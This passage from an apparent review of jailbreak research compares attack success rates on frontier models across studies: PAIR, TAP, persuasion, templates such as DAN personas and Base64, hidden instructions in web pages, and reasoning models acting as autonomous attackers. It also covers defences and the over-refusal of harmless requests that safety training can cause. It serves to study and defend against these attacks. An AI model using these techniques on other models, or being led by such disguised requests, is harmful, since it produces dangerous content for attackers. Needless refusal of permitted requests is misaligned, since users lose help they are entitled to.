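The range of targets probably explains much of the difference. Capability can predict robustness better when a study's targets range from models that get most exam questions wrong to models that get nearly all of them right. Among frontier models, differences in safety work can easily outweigh the smaller differences in capability. For instance, o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable, but one was substantially more robust than the other.

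Many of the competition's attacks also hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page. These indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction may have mistaken it for a legitimate one, so resisting these attacks is partly a different skill from refusing harmful requests.

The two studies' results are compatible if more capable models tend to be safer across the full range of models but capability poorly predicts which of two leading models is safer. Neither study supports relying on capability alone for protection.

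### Recent models as attackers

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can run an attack with very little instruction. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested four of them as attackers in ten-turn conversations with nine target models, covering 70 harmful requests. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation.

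As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 drew out answers with the maximum harm rating for 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71%. These rates apparently count a request if any of the nine targets gave such an answer. The paper's headline rate of 97% uses an even looser standard, counting a request if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded. Results also varied greatly by target. Across all four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave a maximally harmful answer to 90% of requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3%.

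Qwen3 235B, a large reasoning model, succeeded on only 13% of requests as an attacker. It often revealed its tactics to the target, or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A generally capable model can therefore be a poor attacker if it doesn't stick to the task. Panfilov and colleagues had removed much of this problem by modifying their attackers.

To test whether reasoning made the difference, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. Four of 900 replies (0.4%) received the highest rating. With the reasoning models, the share ranged from 2.3% to 7.9% depending on the subject. This suggests reasoning helps, but they tested only one non-reasoning model, on a random subset of the requests.

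A simple defence removed most of DeepSeek-R1's advantage. When the researchers added a reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful, only five of 900 prompts got the highest rating. They didn't measure how often the reminder would make a model refuse harmless requests.

*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida et al., 2026) tested three more recent models as attackers against one another and themselves. The attacker had five turns to get the target to write a persuasive essay against an established fact, such as evolution or the shape of the Earth. Each cell in the table covers 60 conversations, ten on each of six topics.

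| Attacker | Target: Grok 4.20 | Target: Qwen3.5-397B | Target: Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 15% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 40% | 65% |

Opus was the best attacker against every target and the easiest target for every attacker, so skill at attacking evidently doesn't make a model equally good at resisting attacks. As a target, however, Opus often wrote the essay but insisted on a note saying it was one-sided, which still counted as a success. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how willing each model is to write one-sided essays, and could differ for more dangerous requests.

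The capability-gap formula predicts a 31% success rate whenever a model attacks itself. Here the three rates were 0%, 28% and 65%. Their average is 31%, but the formula does not capture the large differences between individual models.

### Small attackers with special training

Training can make a weak model a strong attacker. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to hold conversations of up to ten turns with a target and to detect when it had succeeded. They trained a separate attacker against each well-defended target, and trained TRACE against the same targets for comparison. The table gives success rates on 159 HarmBench requests, with one conversation per request.

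| Target model | Best of eight untrained attacks | TRACE | SEMA-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 47.2% | 54.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 27.7% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 39.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.3% | 3.8% | 38.4% |

The untrained attacks included Crescendo but not PAIR or TAP. With ten conversations per request, SEMA-Auto reached 95.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 91.8% on GPT-5.4.

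The capability-gap formula predicts about a 3% success rate for an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, even with 25 attempts, against a target that scores 80% on the exam. Panfilov and colleagues warned that their framework might fail if training could turn a weak model into a much stronger attacker, because its exam score wouldn't capture the improvement.

They also noted that trained attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets. The results of Feng and colleagues agree, since attackers trained only on Llama-3.1-8B made little progress against the four models in the table. The high success rates therefore depend on training against the target itself, and the rate per conversation doesn't include the many queries this training takes. Such training can also fail, as TRACE's 3.8% success rate on GPT-6 Astra shows.

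Training may not carry over well to new goals either. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on others. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), in which one AI agent tries to manipulate another, reports a much larger gain on tasks the attacker hadn't seen. Its trained attacker succeeded on 67% of very difficult tasks, compared with 1.7% for the same approach using instructions alone.

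Commercial safety testing already uses trained attackers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tested the Beam model before release with attackers trained on a range of techniques, including some that people had used in Gray Swan's public competitions. The attackers could make up to 200 attempts per scenario, more than twice PAIR's usual limit.

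## How has success against leading models changed since 2023?

PAIR and TAP now fail much more often against some developers' models than they did in 2023, but they still succeed on most requests against others. Models already varied in resistance in 2023, when PAIR got harmful answers from Claude 2 on only 6% of requests. In 2025, it got them from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 92%.

### PAIR, TAP and templates by year

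The 2025 figures in the table below come from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025; also titled *The Trojan Knowledge*), which used PAIR and TAP only as baselines. It tested both attacks on four models from that year, using 126 HarmBench requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, cybercrime and other illegal activities. The attacker model was a version of Qwen3-32B modified not to refuse. The 2026 figures come from Luo and Han, who tested somewhat older models, and from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested newer ones from Anthropic.

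| Year and source | Attack | Requests | Judge | Query limit per request | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, PAIR paper | PAIR | 50, AdvBench | GPT-4 | 60 | GPT-4 62%, Llama-2 10%, Claude 2 6% |
| 2023, GPTFuzzer paper | Five best templates | 100, own set | RoBERTa classifier | 5 | Claude 2 over 90%, GPT-4 just over 60% |
| 2024, revised PAIR paper | PAIR | 100, JBB-Behaviors | Llama Guard | 90 | Gemini Pro 73%, GPT-4 48%, Claude 2.1 0% |
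| 2024, TAP paper | TAP | 50, AdvBench | GPT-4 | 340 | GPT-4o 94%, Claude 3 Opus 60% |
| 2025, Wei, Niu and colleagues | PAIR | 126, HarmBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 88%, GPT-oss-120B 19%, Claude Haiku 4.5 3% |
| 2025, Wei, Niu and colleagues | TAP | 126, HarmBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 24 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 90%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86%, GPT-oss-120B 10%, Claude Haiku 4.5 11% |
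| 2026, Luo and Han | TAP | 100, JBB-Behaviors | HarmBench classifier | 80 | GPT-4o 36%, Claude Sonnet 4 17% |
| 2026, Luo and Han | GPTFuzzer | 100, JBB-Behaviors | HarmBench classifier | 80 | GPT-4o 34%, Claude Sonnet 4 1% |
| 2026, Luo and Han | Developer Mode template | 100, JBB-Behaviors | HarmBench classifier | 5 | GPT-4o 0%, Claude Sonnet 4 0% |
| 2026, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* | TAP | 7,826, own set | Four of five models must agree | 24 | Fable 5.1 8.8%, Opus 4.8 8.5%, Fable 5 5.0% |

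Rates within a row are broadly comparable, although the attacker model used against Fable 5.1 was newer than the one used against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The two 2025 rows are also comparable with each other, as are the TAP and GPTFuzzer rows from Luo and Han.

Success rates from different studies are not directly comparable. TAP succeeded on 94% of requests against GPT-4o in one study and 36% in another. The studies used different requests, judges, query limits and maximum reply lengths, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between. A 58-point gap for nominally the same model is large enough to hide almost any trend over the years or create a false one.

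A change of judge alone can produce a gap this large. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) evaluated the same eight attacks on three models using three procedures, which gave average success rates of 68%, 20% and 27%. The persuasion attack PAP's success rate was 53% under one procedure and 7% under another.

The choice of judge matters less for the 2025 rows. Wei, Niu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their main judge and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a second. PAIR's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 81% with one judge and 88% with the other, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 3% with both. The table uses the second judge's verdicts because the main judge's figures for PAIR on GPT-oss-120B contain an error. The shares of full successes, partial successes, vacuous replies and refusals add up to 139%.

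Both judges were also targets in the experiment, so they may have been biased when they scored their own replies. However, the pattern was much the same when GPT-5-mini, which wasn't a target, scored replies to 162 requests from the StrongREJECT set. By its scores, PAIR succeeded on around 90% of requests against the two Gemini models, 10% against GPT-oss-120B and 5% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

The check against human labels is less convincing. Ten doctoral researchers in electrical engineering and computer science scored 40 replies. Five of them saw only the prompt and the reply, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.52. The other five also read the judge's reasoning, and their correlation was 0.90. Because many of the requests concerned chemistry or biology, Wei, Niu and colleagues conclude that the judge is well calibrated when people have the relevant knowledge. But the judge's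 reasoning may simply have persuaded the second group to agree with its scores.

### Developers differ more than years

In the 2025 rows, the same attacks succeeded about nine times in ten on Google's models and about one time in ten or less on Anthropic's. Each attack could send only about 25 prompts per request, so an unusually long search doesn't explain the Gemini results. Without an attack, the plain request worked 16% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

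Testing several generations of models with the same procedure gives better evidence of change. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 models on one platform, whose 46 tests included PAIR. They left the providers' content filters on because users encounter the models that way. The table shows each model's resistance to PAIR from 0 to 100, where a higher score is safer.

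| Model | Resistance to PAIR |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 |
| Gemini 3 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 75 |
| Claude 4.5 | 96 |

OpenAI's score rose by 70 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5. This is much stronger evidence of progress than the falling GPT percentages in the first table, because the test stayed the same. But Gemini 3 came out after GPT-5 and scored only 15 points higher than GPT-4o, so the improvement at OpenAI wasn't part of a general trend.

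The results for Anthropic's models don't show steady improvement either. PAIR almost never worked on Claude 2 or 2.1, but it succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude 3 Opus. These figures come from different tests, so they don't prove that Claude became less robust in 2024, but they make it hard to argue that the low rates on Claude Haiku 4.5 are the end of a long decline. In the 2026 row, where the test was nearly the same for all three models, the newest model had the highest rate.

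Claude 2 resisted PAIR in 2023 but not GPTFuzzer's templates, so a low success rate for one attack can be a misleading guide to how well a model resists others. The two tests used different questions and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### How long it takes an expert

AISI measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours for the second. The team had still broken every system it had tested.

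Unlike the success rates of PAIR and TAP, the time specialists take to break a model reflects the effort a determined attacker would need, because specialists can invent a new kind of attack when the old ones fail. Davies calls it a rough metric, and the comparison covers only two models. His team broke the first with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes didn't include any time to invent one. Part of the increase may therefore have come from the second developer blocking familiar attacks, which would have forced the team to look for something new.

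The time needed to break a model also depends on the subject of the request. One model took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies says this is why a model can look robust in its developer's safety report, and then screenshots of it saying something toxic can appear on social media a few days later. An average over all the requests in HarmBench or JBB-Behaviors would hide this difference.

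The time required again varied widely between developers, with some companies' latest models taking around 30 minutes and others around five hours. Davies has seen much less progress on models with downloadable weights, because an attacker can alter the weights to remove the safeguards.

### What a reliable jailbreak costs

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, estimates the cost of an attack in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Against the cinema assistant, a universal jailbreak would have to reveal more than three quarters of the endings in the catalogue. Looking for a universal jailbreak is closer to GPTFuzzer's search for a good template than to PAIR's search for one working prompt.

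FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components and built a program that recombines them automatically. FAR.AI then sent four models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably over $14,000 |
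| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably over $14,000 |

The cheapest and most expensive models differ in cost by a factor of at least 240. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two weaker models, some made from components anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

The estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's program. For some models, an attacker with more expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 is therefore a lower bound for one way of searching, and a specialist with a new idea might spend less. The two stronger models may also still answer some harmful requests, because a jailbreak that works on half the requests in a subject would not count.

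### One message or a conversation

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports tests of 15 closed models by Cisco, which sells AI security products. Each model received 2,006 single-turn attack prompts and about 470 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. Success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for single-turn attacks and from 8% to 88% for multi-turn attacks.

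| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.0% | 7.9% |

These rates are per attack, not per request after many tries. PAIR's results are not directly comparable with those of either test, because PAIR adapts its prompts as the multi-turn attacks do but sends each one in a new conversation.

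Conley and Chang emphasise that a model's single-turn rate doesn't predict its multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same single-turn rate, but GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate is more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations than against single prompts. The two tests used different prompts, so the number of turns may not be the only reason for these gaps. Cisco chose many of the prompts because they were effective, and included topics such as profanity and specialised advice, so the rates don't measure how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer.

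Newer versions resisted attacks no better than their predecessors in the multi-turn test. The attack success rate was 23.5% for GPT-5.2 and 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.4% for Sonnet 4.6. It rose from 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 16.2% for Opus 4.6, though that difference could partly be chance. Models released several months apart can therefore show almost no improvement, even at companies whose models are among the more robust.

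These studies used different methods, but their results are largely similar on which developers' models are easier to break. Gemini and Grok models were easier to break than the leading Claude and GPT models in the PAIR test by Deniz and colleagues, in FAR.AI's cost estimates and in Cisco's conversation tests. This consistency is better evidence of a real difference than any single percentage.

### Why some models became harder to break

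Developers can train a model to refuse attacks they already know. Luo and Han think the old persona templates probably failed on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 because safety training had targeted fixed personas. Static disguises such as encodings and role-play succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

This protection doesn't stop every template. Luo and Han also tested SeqBreak, a template attack that disguises the request inside a structured format. With 36 queries per request, it succeeded on 98% of requests against GPT-4o and 60% against Claude Sonnet 4, far more than TAP did with 80. Role-play also still works some of the time. It was the most successful of the five conversation strategies that Conley and Chang compared, with a 30% success rate across all models.

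PAIR and TAP have been public since 2023, so developers have had time to train against prompts like theirs. A low success rate for these two may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model resists other attacks. In the experiment by Wei, Niu and colleagues, an attack that splits a request into innocent-looking questions and combines the answers succeeded on 79% of requests against Claude Haiku 4.5, by the main judge's count. But the attacker model could fully answer 98 of the 126 requests (78%) without asking the target anything. The 79% may therefore come largely from what the attacker already knew, and isn't good evidence of a weakness in Claude.

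Safety training can make models refuse harmless requests, which attack success rates don't measure. Deniz and colleagues found that models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more of these requests, and that a model could score 99.3 on safety while refusing one in three. Later training can also undo the protection. One model's robustness score was 2.6, compared with 56.9 for another model with the same base architecture. They attribute the low score to distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, without a further step that corrects the model's own answers.

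Reasoning before answering might also help models resist attacks, because it gives them a chance to notice what a prompt is really asking. The best evidence in these studies is Cisco's test of Grok 4.1 Fast, where the attack success rate was lower with reasoning on, falling from 88% to 43% in the multi-turn test and from 34% to 24% in the single-turn test. This is only one model, and reasoning is evidently not enough alone, since PAIR still succeeded on 92% of requests against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers. Luo and Han switched reasoning off in their targets, so their rates may overstate how easily the same models could be jailbroken in normal use.

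The third explanation is that developers have put classifiers around the model to block harmful prompts or replies. Davies attributes much of the improvement to targeted investment of this kind. Classifiers that concentrate on biological misuse would explain why one model took hours to break on that subject and minutes on others. FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards it tested came from more than a year of work on several layers. Among the methods developers use, it lists refusal training, filters on prompts and replies, and monitors that read a model's reasoning.

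Experiments with added filters support this. When Wei, Niu and colleagues put Llama Guard 3 in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, PAIR and TAP succeeded considerably less often, while rewording the prompts gave only modest protection. But outside classifiers probably don't explain why PAIR did so badly on GPT-oss-120B. That model's weights are public and anyone can run it without OpenAI's filters, so its resistance more likely comes from its own training or reasoning.

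None of these studies can show how much each cause contributed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes this limit in its own results, where Vicuna was the easiest of the three targets but the models differed in design, training and settings. The Grok comparison is the only one here that comes close to changing a single factor in a leading model.

Where classifiers have made successful jailbreaks rarer, the ones that still work may be more useful to an attacker. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks worsened five Claude models' answers to biology questions. More capable models lost less ability, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost very little under nearly all of the attacks. Most of the jailbreaks don't get past the classifiers that now protect these models, but one, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, bypassed the deployed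 safeguards and left the model's ability almost intact.

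## What still gets through the models of 2026?

PAIR and TAP still get harmful answers from recent Anthropic models on roughly 5% to 9% of requests, while old static disguises almost never work. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports these results from tests of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories.

### Four kinds of attack

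The attacker models were uncensored versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so they wouldn't refuse to write the prompts. They reached the targets through a hosted interface that returned only text. Franco used four families of attack:

- TAP searched a small tree, with at most 24 prompts per request.
- PAIR ran eight streams of up to 12 rounds, or at most 96 prompts, and stopped at the first success.
- PAP sent one persuasive rewrite of each request.
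- H4RM3L applied six static attacks: Base64 encoding, a character cipher, splitting the request into pieces, priming the model with a few examples, a DAN-style persona, and the format of a Wikipedia article.

A reply counted as a jailbreak if at least four of five judge models called it harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% (667 of 7,826) | 5.0% (393 of 7,826) | 8.75% (685 of 7,826) |
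| PAIR, partial | 7.7% (333 of 4,346) | 4.7% (177 of 3,766) | not run |
| PAP | 3.0% (235 of 7,826) | 0.4% (33 of 7,826) | 7.6% (597 of 7,826) |
| H4RM3L | 0.17% (80 of 46,956) | 0.04% (17 of 46,956) | not run |

The H4RM3L rates are per attempt, with six attempts per request, while the others are per request. Even if every H4RM3L success came from a different request, the six static attacks together would have succeeded on 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of requests to Fable 5, still far below TAP's rates.

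PAIR didn't cover the same requests as TAP, so their overall results, in which PAIR appears slightly weaker, aren't directly comparable. PAIR reached 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5, where a technical fault stopped the run. Franco gave up on running it against Fable 5.1 because of the cost. Judging by the counts, PAIR finished three whole categories on Fable 5, about 2,370 requests. It found 156 jailbreaks in those categories to TAP's 117, using up to four times as many prompts. On Opus 4.8, PAIR found more jailbreaks than TAP in cybersecurity (134 to 83) but fewer in criminal and economic harm (47 to 117).

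An earlier version of *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reported a success rate above 11% for the strongest attack on Opus 4.8. The current version reports 8.5%, probably because the study switched from three judges to a stricter panel of five.

That first version is dated 15 June 2026, so its Fable 5 results describe the model before a later fix. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic released the model on 9 June and that the US government restricted it three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The model returned on 1 July with that problem addressed.

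### Most successes came early

About half of TAP's successes came in the first round, which sends at most three of the 24 prompts. The study's breakdown by round gives 247 of 477 successes on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. These totals don't match the table above, so the shares are more useful than the counts. PAIR's successes on Opus 4.8 were more spread out but still concentrated in the first two rounds.

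Franco attributes the remaining jailbreaks mainly to adaptive attacks, which rewrite a prompt in response to refusals. But about half of TAP's successes come from its first prompts, which the attacker writes before the target has replied, so they can't depend on reading a refusal. These prompts probably do better than static attacks because a language model wrote each one for a particular request.

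### Counting only the prompts a model answered

Some of the difference between the models comes from how often they replied at all. Across TAP and PAP together, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in only 56.1%. An empty reply can't be a jailbreak, so Franco also calculated the success rate among answered attempts, which is

$$\frac{\text{success rate over all attempts}}{\text{share of attempts answered}}$$

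The published rates for TAP on Fable 5 imply that the model answered about 51.5% of attempts. Dividing the original rate of 5.02% by 0.515 gives 9.7%, almost twice as high.

| Attack and attempts counted | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.75% |
| TAP, answered only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP, all | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAP, answered only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

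When empty responses are excluded, TAP's success rates on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are almost equal, so Fable 5's apparent advantage against TAP comes mostly from returning empty responses more often. Persuasion's success rates still differ widely across the three models.

"Answered" here means only that the reply wasn't empty, so the cinema assistant has answered even if it writes that it can't discuss the ending. Chat models don't usually refuse with an empty reply, so one may mean that a separate filter stopped the exchange. Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk cybersecurity work on Fable 5, such as developing exploits, until it can better limit access to people it trusts. TAP's success rate in cybersecurity was 0.6% on Fable 5, compared with 11.4% on Opus 4.8. Franco notes that the study doesn't model the safeguards around a deployed product, such as output filters, which would lower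 success further. But the Fable 5 results may already include some blocking by the provider.

For an attacker, an empty reply is as much a failure as a refusal, so the rate over all attempts is the better measure of what gets through. The rate among answered attempts helps explain the difference between models, but it is calculated on a different set of prompts for each model. If Fable 5 left the most obviously dangerous prompts unanswered, the prompts it did answer aren't equivalent to the ones Opus 4.8 answered.

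### Why the newest model wasn't the most robust

TAP and PAP together had a success rate of 5.8% on Opus 4.8, 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1, the newest model. Fable 5.1 produced 856 more jailbreaks than Fable 5, and PAP accounts for 564 of them. PAP sends a single persuasive message and never revises it, yet it worked on Fable 5.1 almost as often as a full TAP search.

Among answered attempts, persuasion worked about 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. Fable 5.1 also answers more prompts, but that explains little of the rise in persuasion's overall success rate.

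The attacker model also changed. Franco used a version of Qwen3-32B against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B against Fable 5.1. For TAP, the model that scored replies during the search changed too. Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped both attacks about equally, whereas PAP's success rate rose 18-fold and TAP's by only three quarters. This argument isn't convincing on its own, because the attacker model's skill may matter more in PAP, which has one try at writing a good message, than in TAP, which has 24.

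The results by category are harder to attribute to the attacker. With the same new attacker, PAP succeeded on 15.7% of criminal and economic requests but on only 1.2% of cybersecurity requests. TAP's success on child-safety requests fell by almost half between the two Fable models, which a stronger attacker wouldn't cause. Fable 5.1 is probably more open to persuasion, but the size of the change is uncertain, as Franco acknowledges. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would resolve the uncertainty. Sending the old PAP prompts to Fable 5.1 would too, and would be easy because PAP's prompts don't depend on the target's responses.

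### Different weak spots

The table shows success rates in seven of the ten categories:

| Category | TAP: Opus 4.8 | TAP: Fable 5 | TAP: Fable 5.1 | PAP: Opus 4.8 | PAP: Fable 5 | PAP: Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 11.3% |
| Privacy and data | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Criminal and economic | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 15.7% |
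| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Information and politics | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.7% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| Decisions and cognition | 5.0% | 5.9% | 10.9% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 8.2% |
| Child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 4.6% |

Opus 4.8 is weakest on child safety and technical requests, while Fable 5.1 is weakest on requests that a professional or fictional purpose could plausibly justify. Differences are sharper between subcategories. With TAP and PAP combined, the highest rates were 45.6% for psychological manipulation on Fable 5.1, 26.7% for phishing and ransomware on Opus 4.8, and 21.7% for misinformation on Fable 5. Because these are the highest rates among 55 subcategories, some with only a few dozen requests, chance may have raised them a little.

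Models that improved against one attack didn't always improve against another. On child safety, TAP's success rate fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, but PAP's rose from 0.1% to 4.6%. Averaged over both attacks, the two models were almost equal. A company that tests a new version only with TAP would see the improvement but miss the new weakness to PAP.

### Does rewriting beat templates?

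Franco concludes that disguising a request with fixed transformations is no longer a viable attack on frontier models. The results support this for the six H4RM3L attacks on two Anthropic models. PAP is the fairest comparison because, like H4RM3L, it gets one attempt and no feedback. A PAP prompt was about 18 times as likely to succeed as a H4RM3L prompt on Opus 4.8, and about 12 times as likely on Fable 5.

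The conclusion doesn't apply to templates in general. The H4RM3L techniques are old and public, so developers have had time to train models against them. The study also didn't search for new templates, as GPTFuzzer does. In Luo and Han's tests on Claude Sonnet 4, GPTFuzzer did worse than TAP, but the newer template attack SeqBreak did far better than both.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* shows how well new static attacks can work. Its researchers expected companies to have patched widely shared prompts, so most of its 67 components are new versions of known techniques. They combined these into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. All the attacks are static, although some send a scripted follow-up. The table counts those that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one subject:

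| Target model | From 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Opus 4.8, Fable 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

More than three quarters of the expert's static attacks passed this test on Grok 4.5. Static attacks can therefore be very effective against a leading model in 2026, depending on who wrote them.

The zeros for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 seem to support Franco's conclusion, but a template could miss the 75% threshold and still succeed several times as often as TAP did in Franco's tests. FAR.AI expects iterative attacks to do better on the most robust models, where it says static attacks tend to level off. It left iterative attacks out because searching against a live target costs too much to repeat for every combination and request.

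The change of attacker model also complicates the comparison, because PAIR, TAP and PAP can all improve with a better attacker, while a Base64 encoding stays the same. Filters around the model could also affect the attacks differently. In experiments by Chu and colleagues, added classifiers stopped familiar templates almost completely but let through some of PAIR's and TAP's prompts. Franco's comparison may therefore understate the gap between rewriting and old templates on a fully protected product, and it doesn't show how new templates would do.

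### Other developers and newer models

PAIR also fails against some models built on smaller budgets than Anthropic's. In tests by Deniz and colleagues, Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-27B averaged 99.5 out of 100 on three jailbreak tests, one of which was PAIR. Even if it scored 100 on the other two, it must have scored at least 98.5 against PAIR, higher than Claude 4.5's 96. But it scored only 85.6, one of the lowest scores among the top 20 models, on a set of tests that mostly measure whether a model refuses undisguised harmful requests. A model that resists PAIR can evidently be less reliable at refusing such requests.

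Across all the models that Deniz and colleagues tested, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to score lower for answering harmless requests (correlation −0.39). Gemini 3, which PAIR jailbroke easily, scored 94.4 for answering harmless requests, while Claude 4.5 scored 82.3 and Qwen3.5-27B 79.6.

For models released in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results from its own single-turn and multi-turn attacks. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the rate was 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are lower than TAP's, but they are for single attempts, while a TAP search in Franco's study had up to 24. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 24 attempts at a chemical request would succeed about 76% of the time on Gemini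 4 Neon and 29% on GPT-6.2 Astra. The real figures would probably be lower, because successes tend to cluster on the easier requests.

### Training a model to ignore the disguise

A developer can also train a model directly against prompts like PAIR's. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. If the cinema assistant refuses to say how a film ends, it should also refuse when the question is written as a dialogue between two ushers.

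The simpler version, called BCT, records the model's refusals of plain requests and trains it to repeat them when it sees the disguised versions. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that a model trained this way memorises particular wordings. In their method, OPCT, the model being trained (the student) writes its own reply to the disguised prompt. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) then rates how likely it would be to write each token of that reply after seeing only the plain request. For token $y_t$, the difference is

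$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\tilde{x}$ is the disguised prompt, $x$ is the plain request and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. If the student begins to describe the last scene, the teacher finds those words very unlikely, $\delta_t$ is large, and training makes the student less likely to write them again.

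Han and colleagues trained three small models on 100 HarmBench requests paired with PAIR prompts, then tested them on other requests. They used two attacks. The first replayed stored PAIR prompts. The second used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model. The table shows success rates:

| Target model | Stored PAIR prompts: no defence | BCT | OPCT | Trained attacker: no defence | BCT | OPCT |
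|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0% | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2% | 0% | 1.1% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

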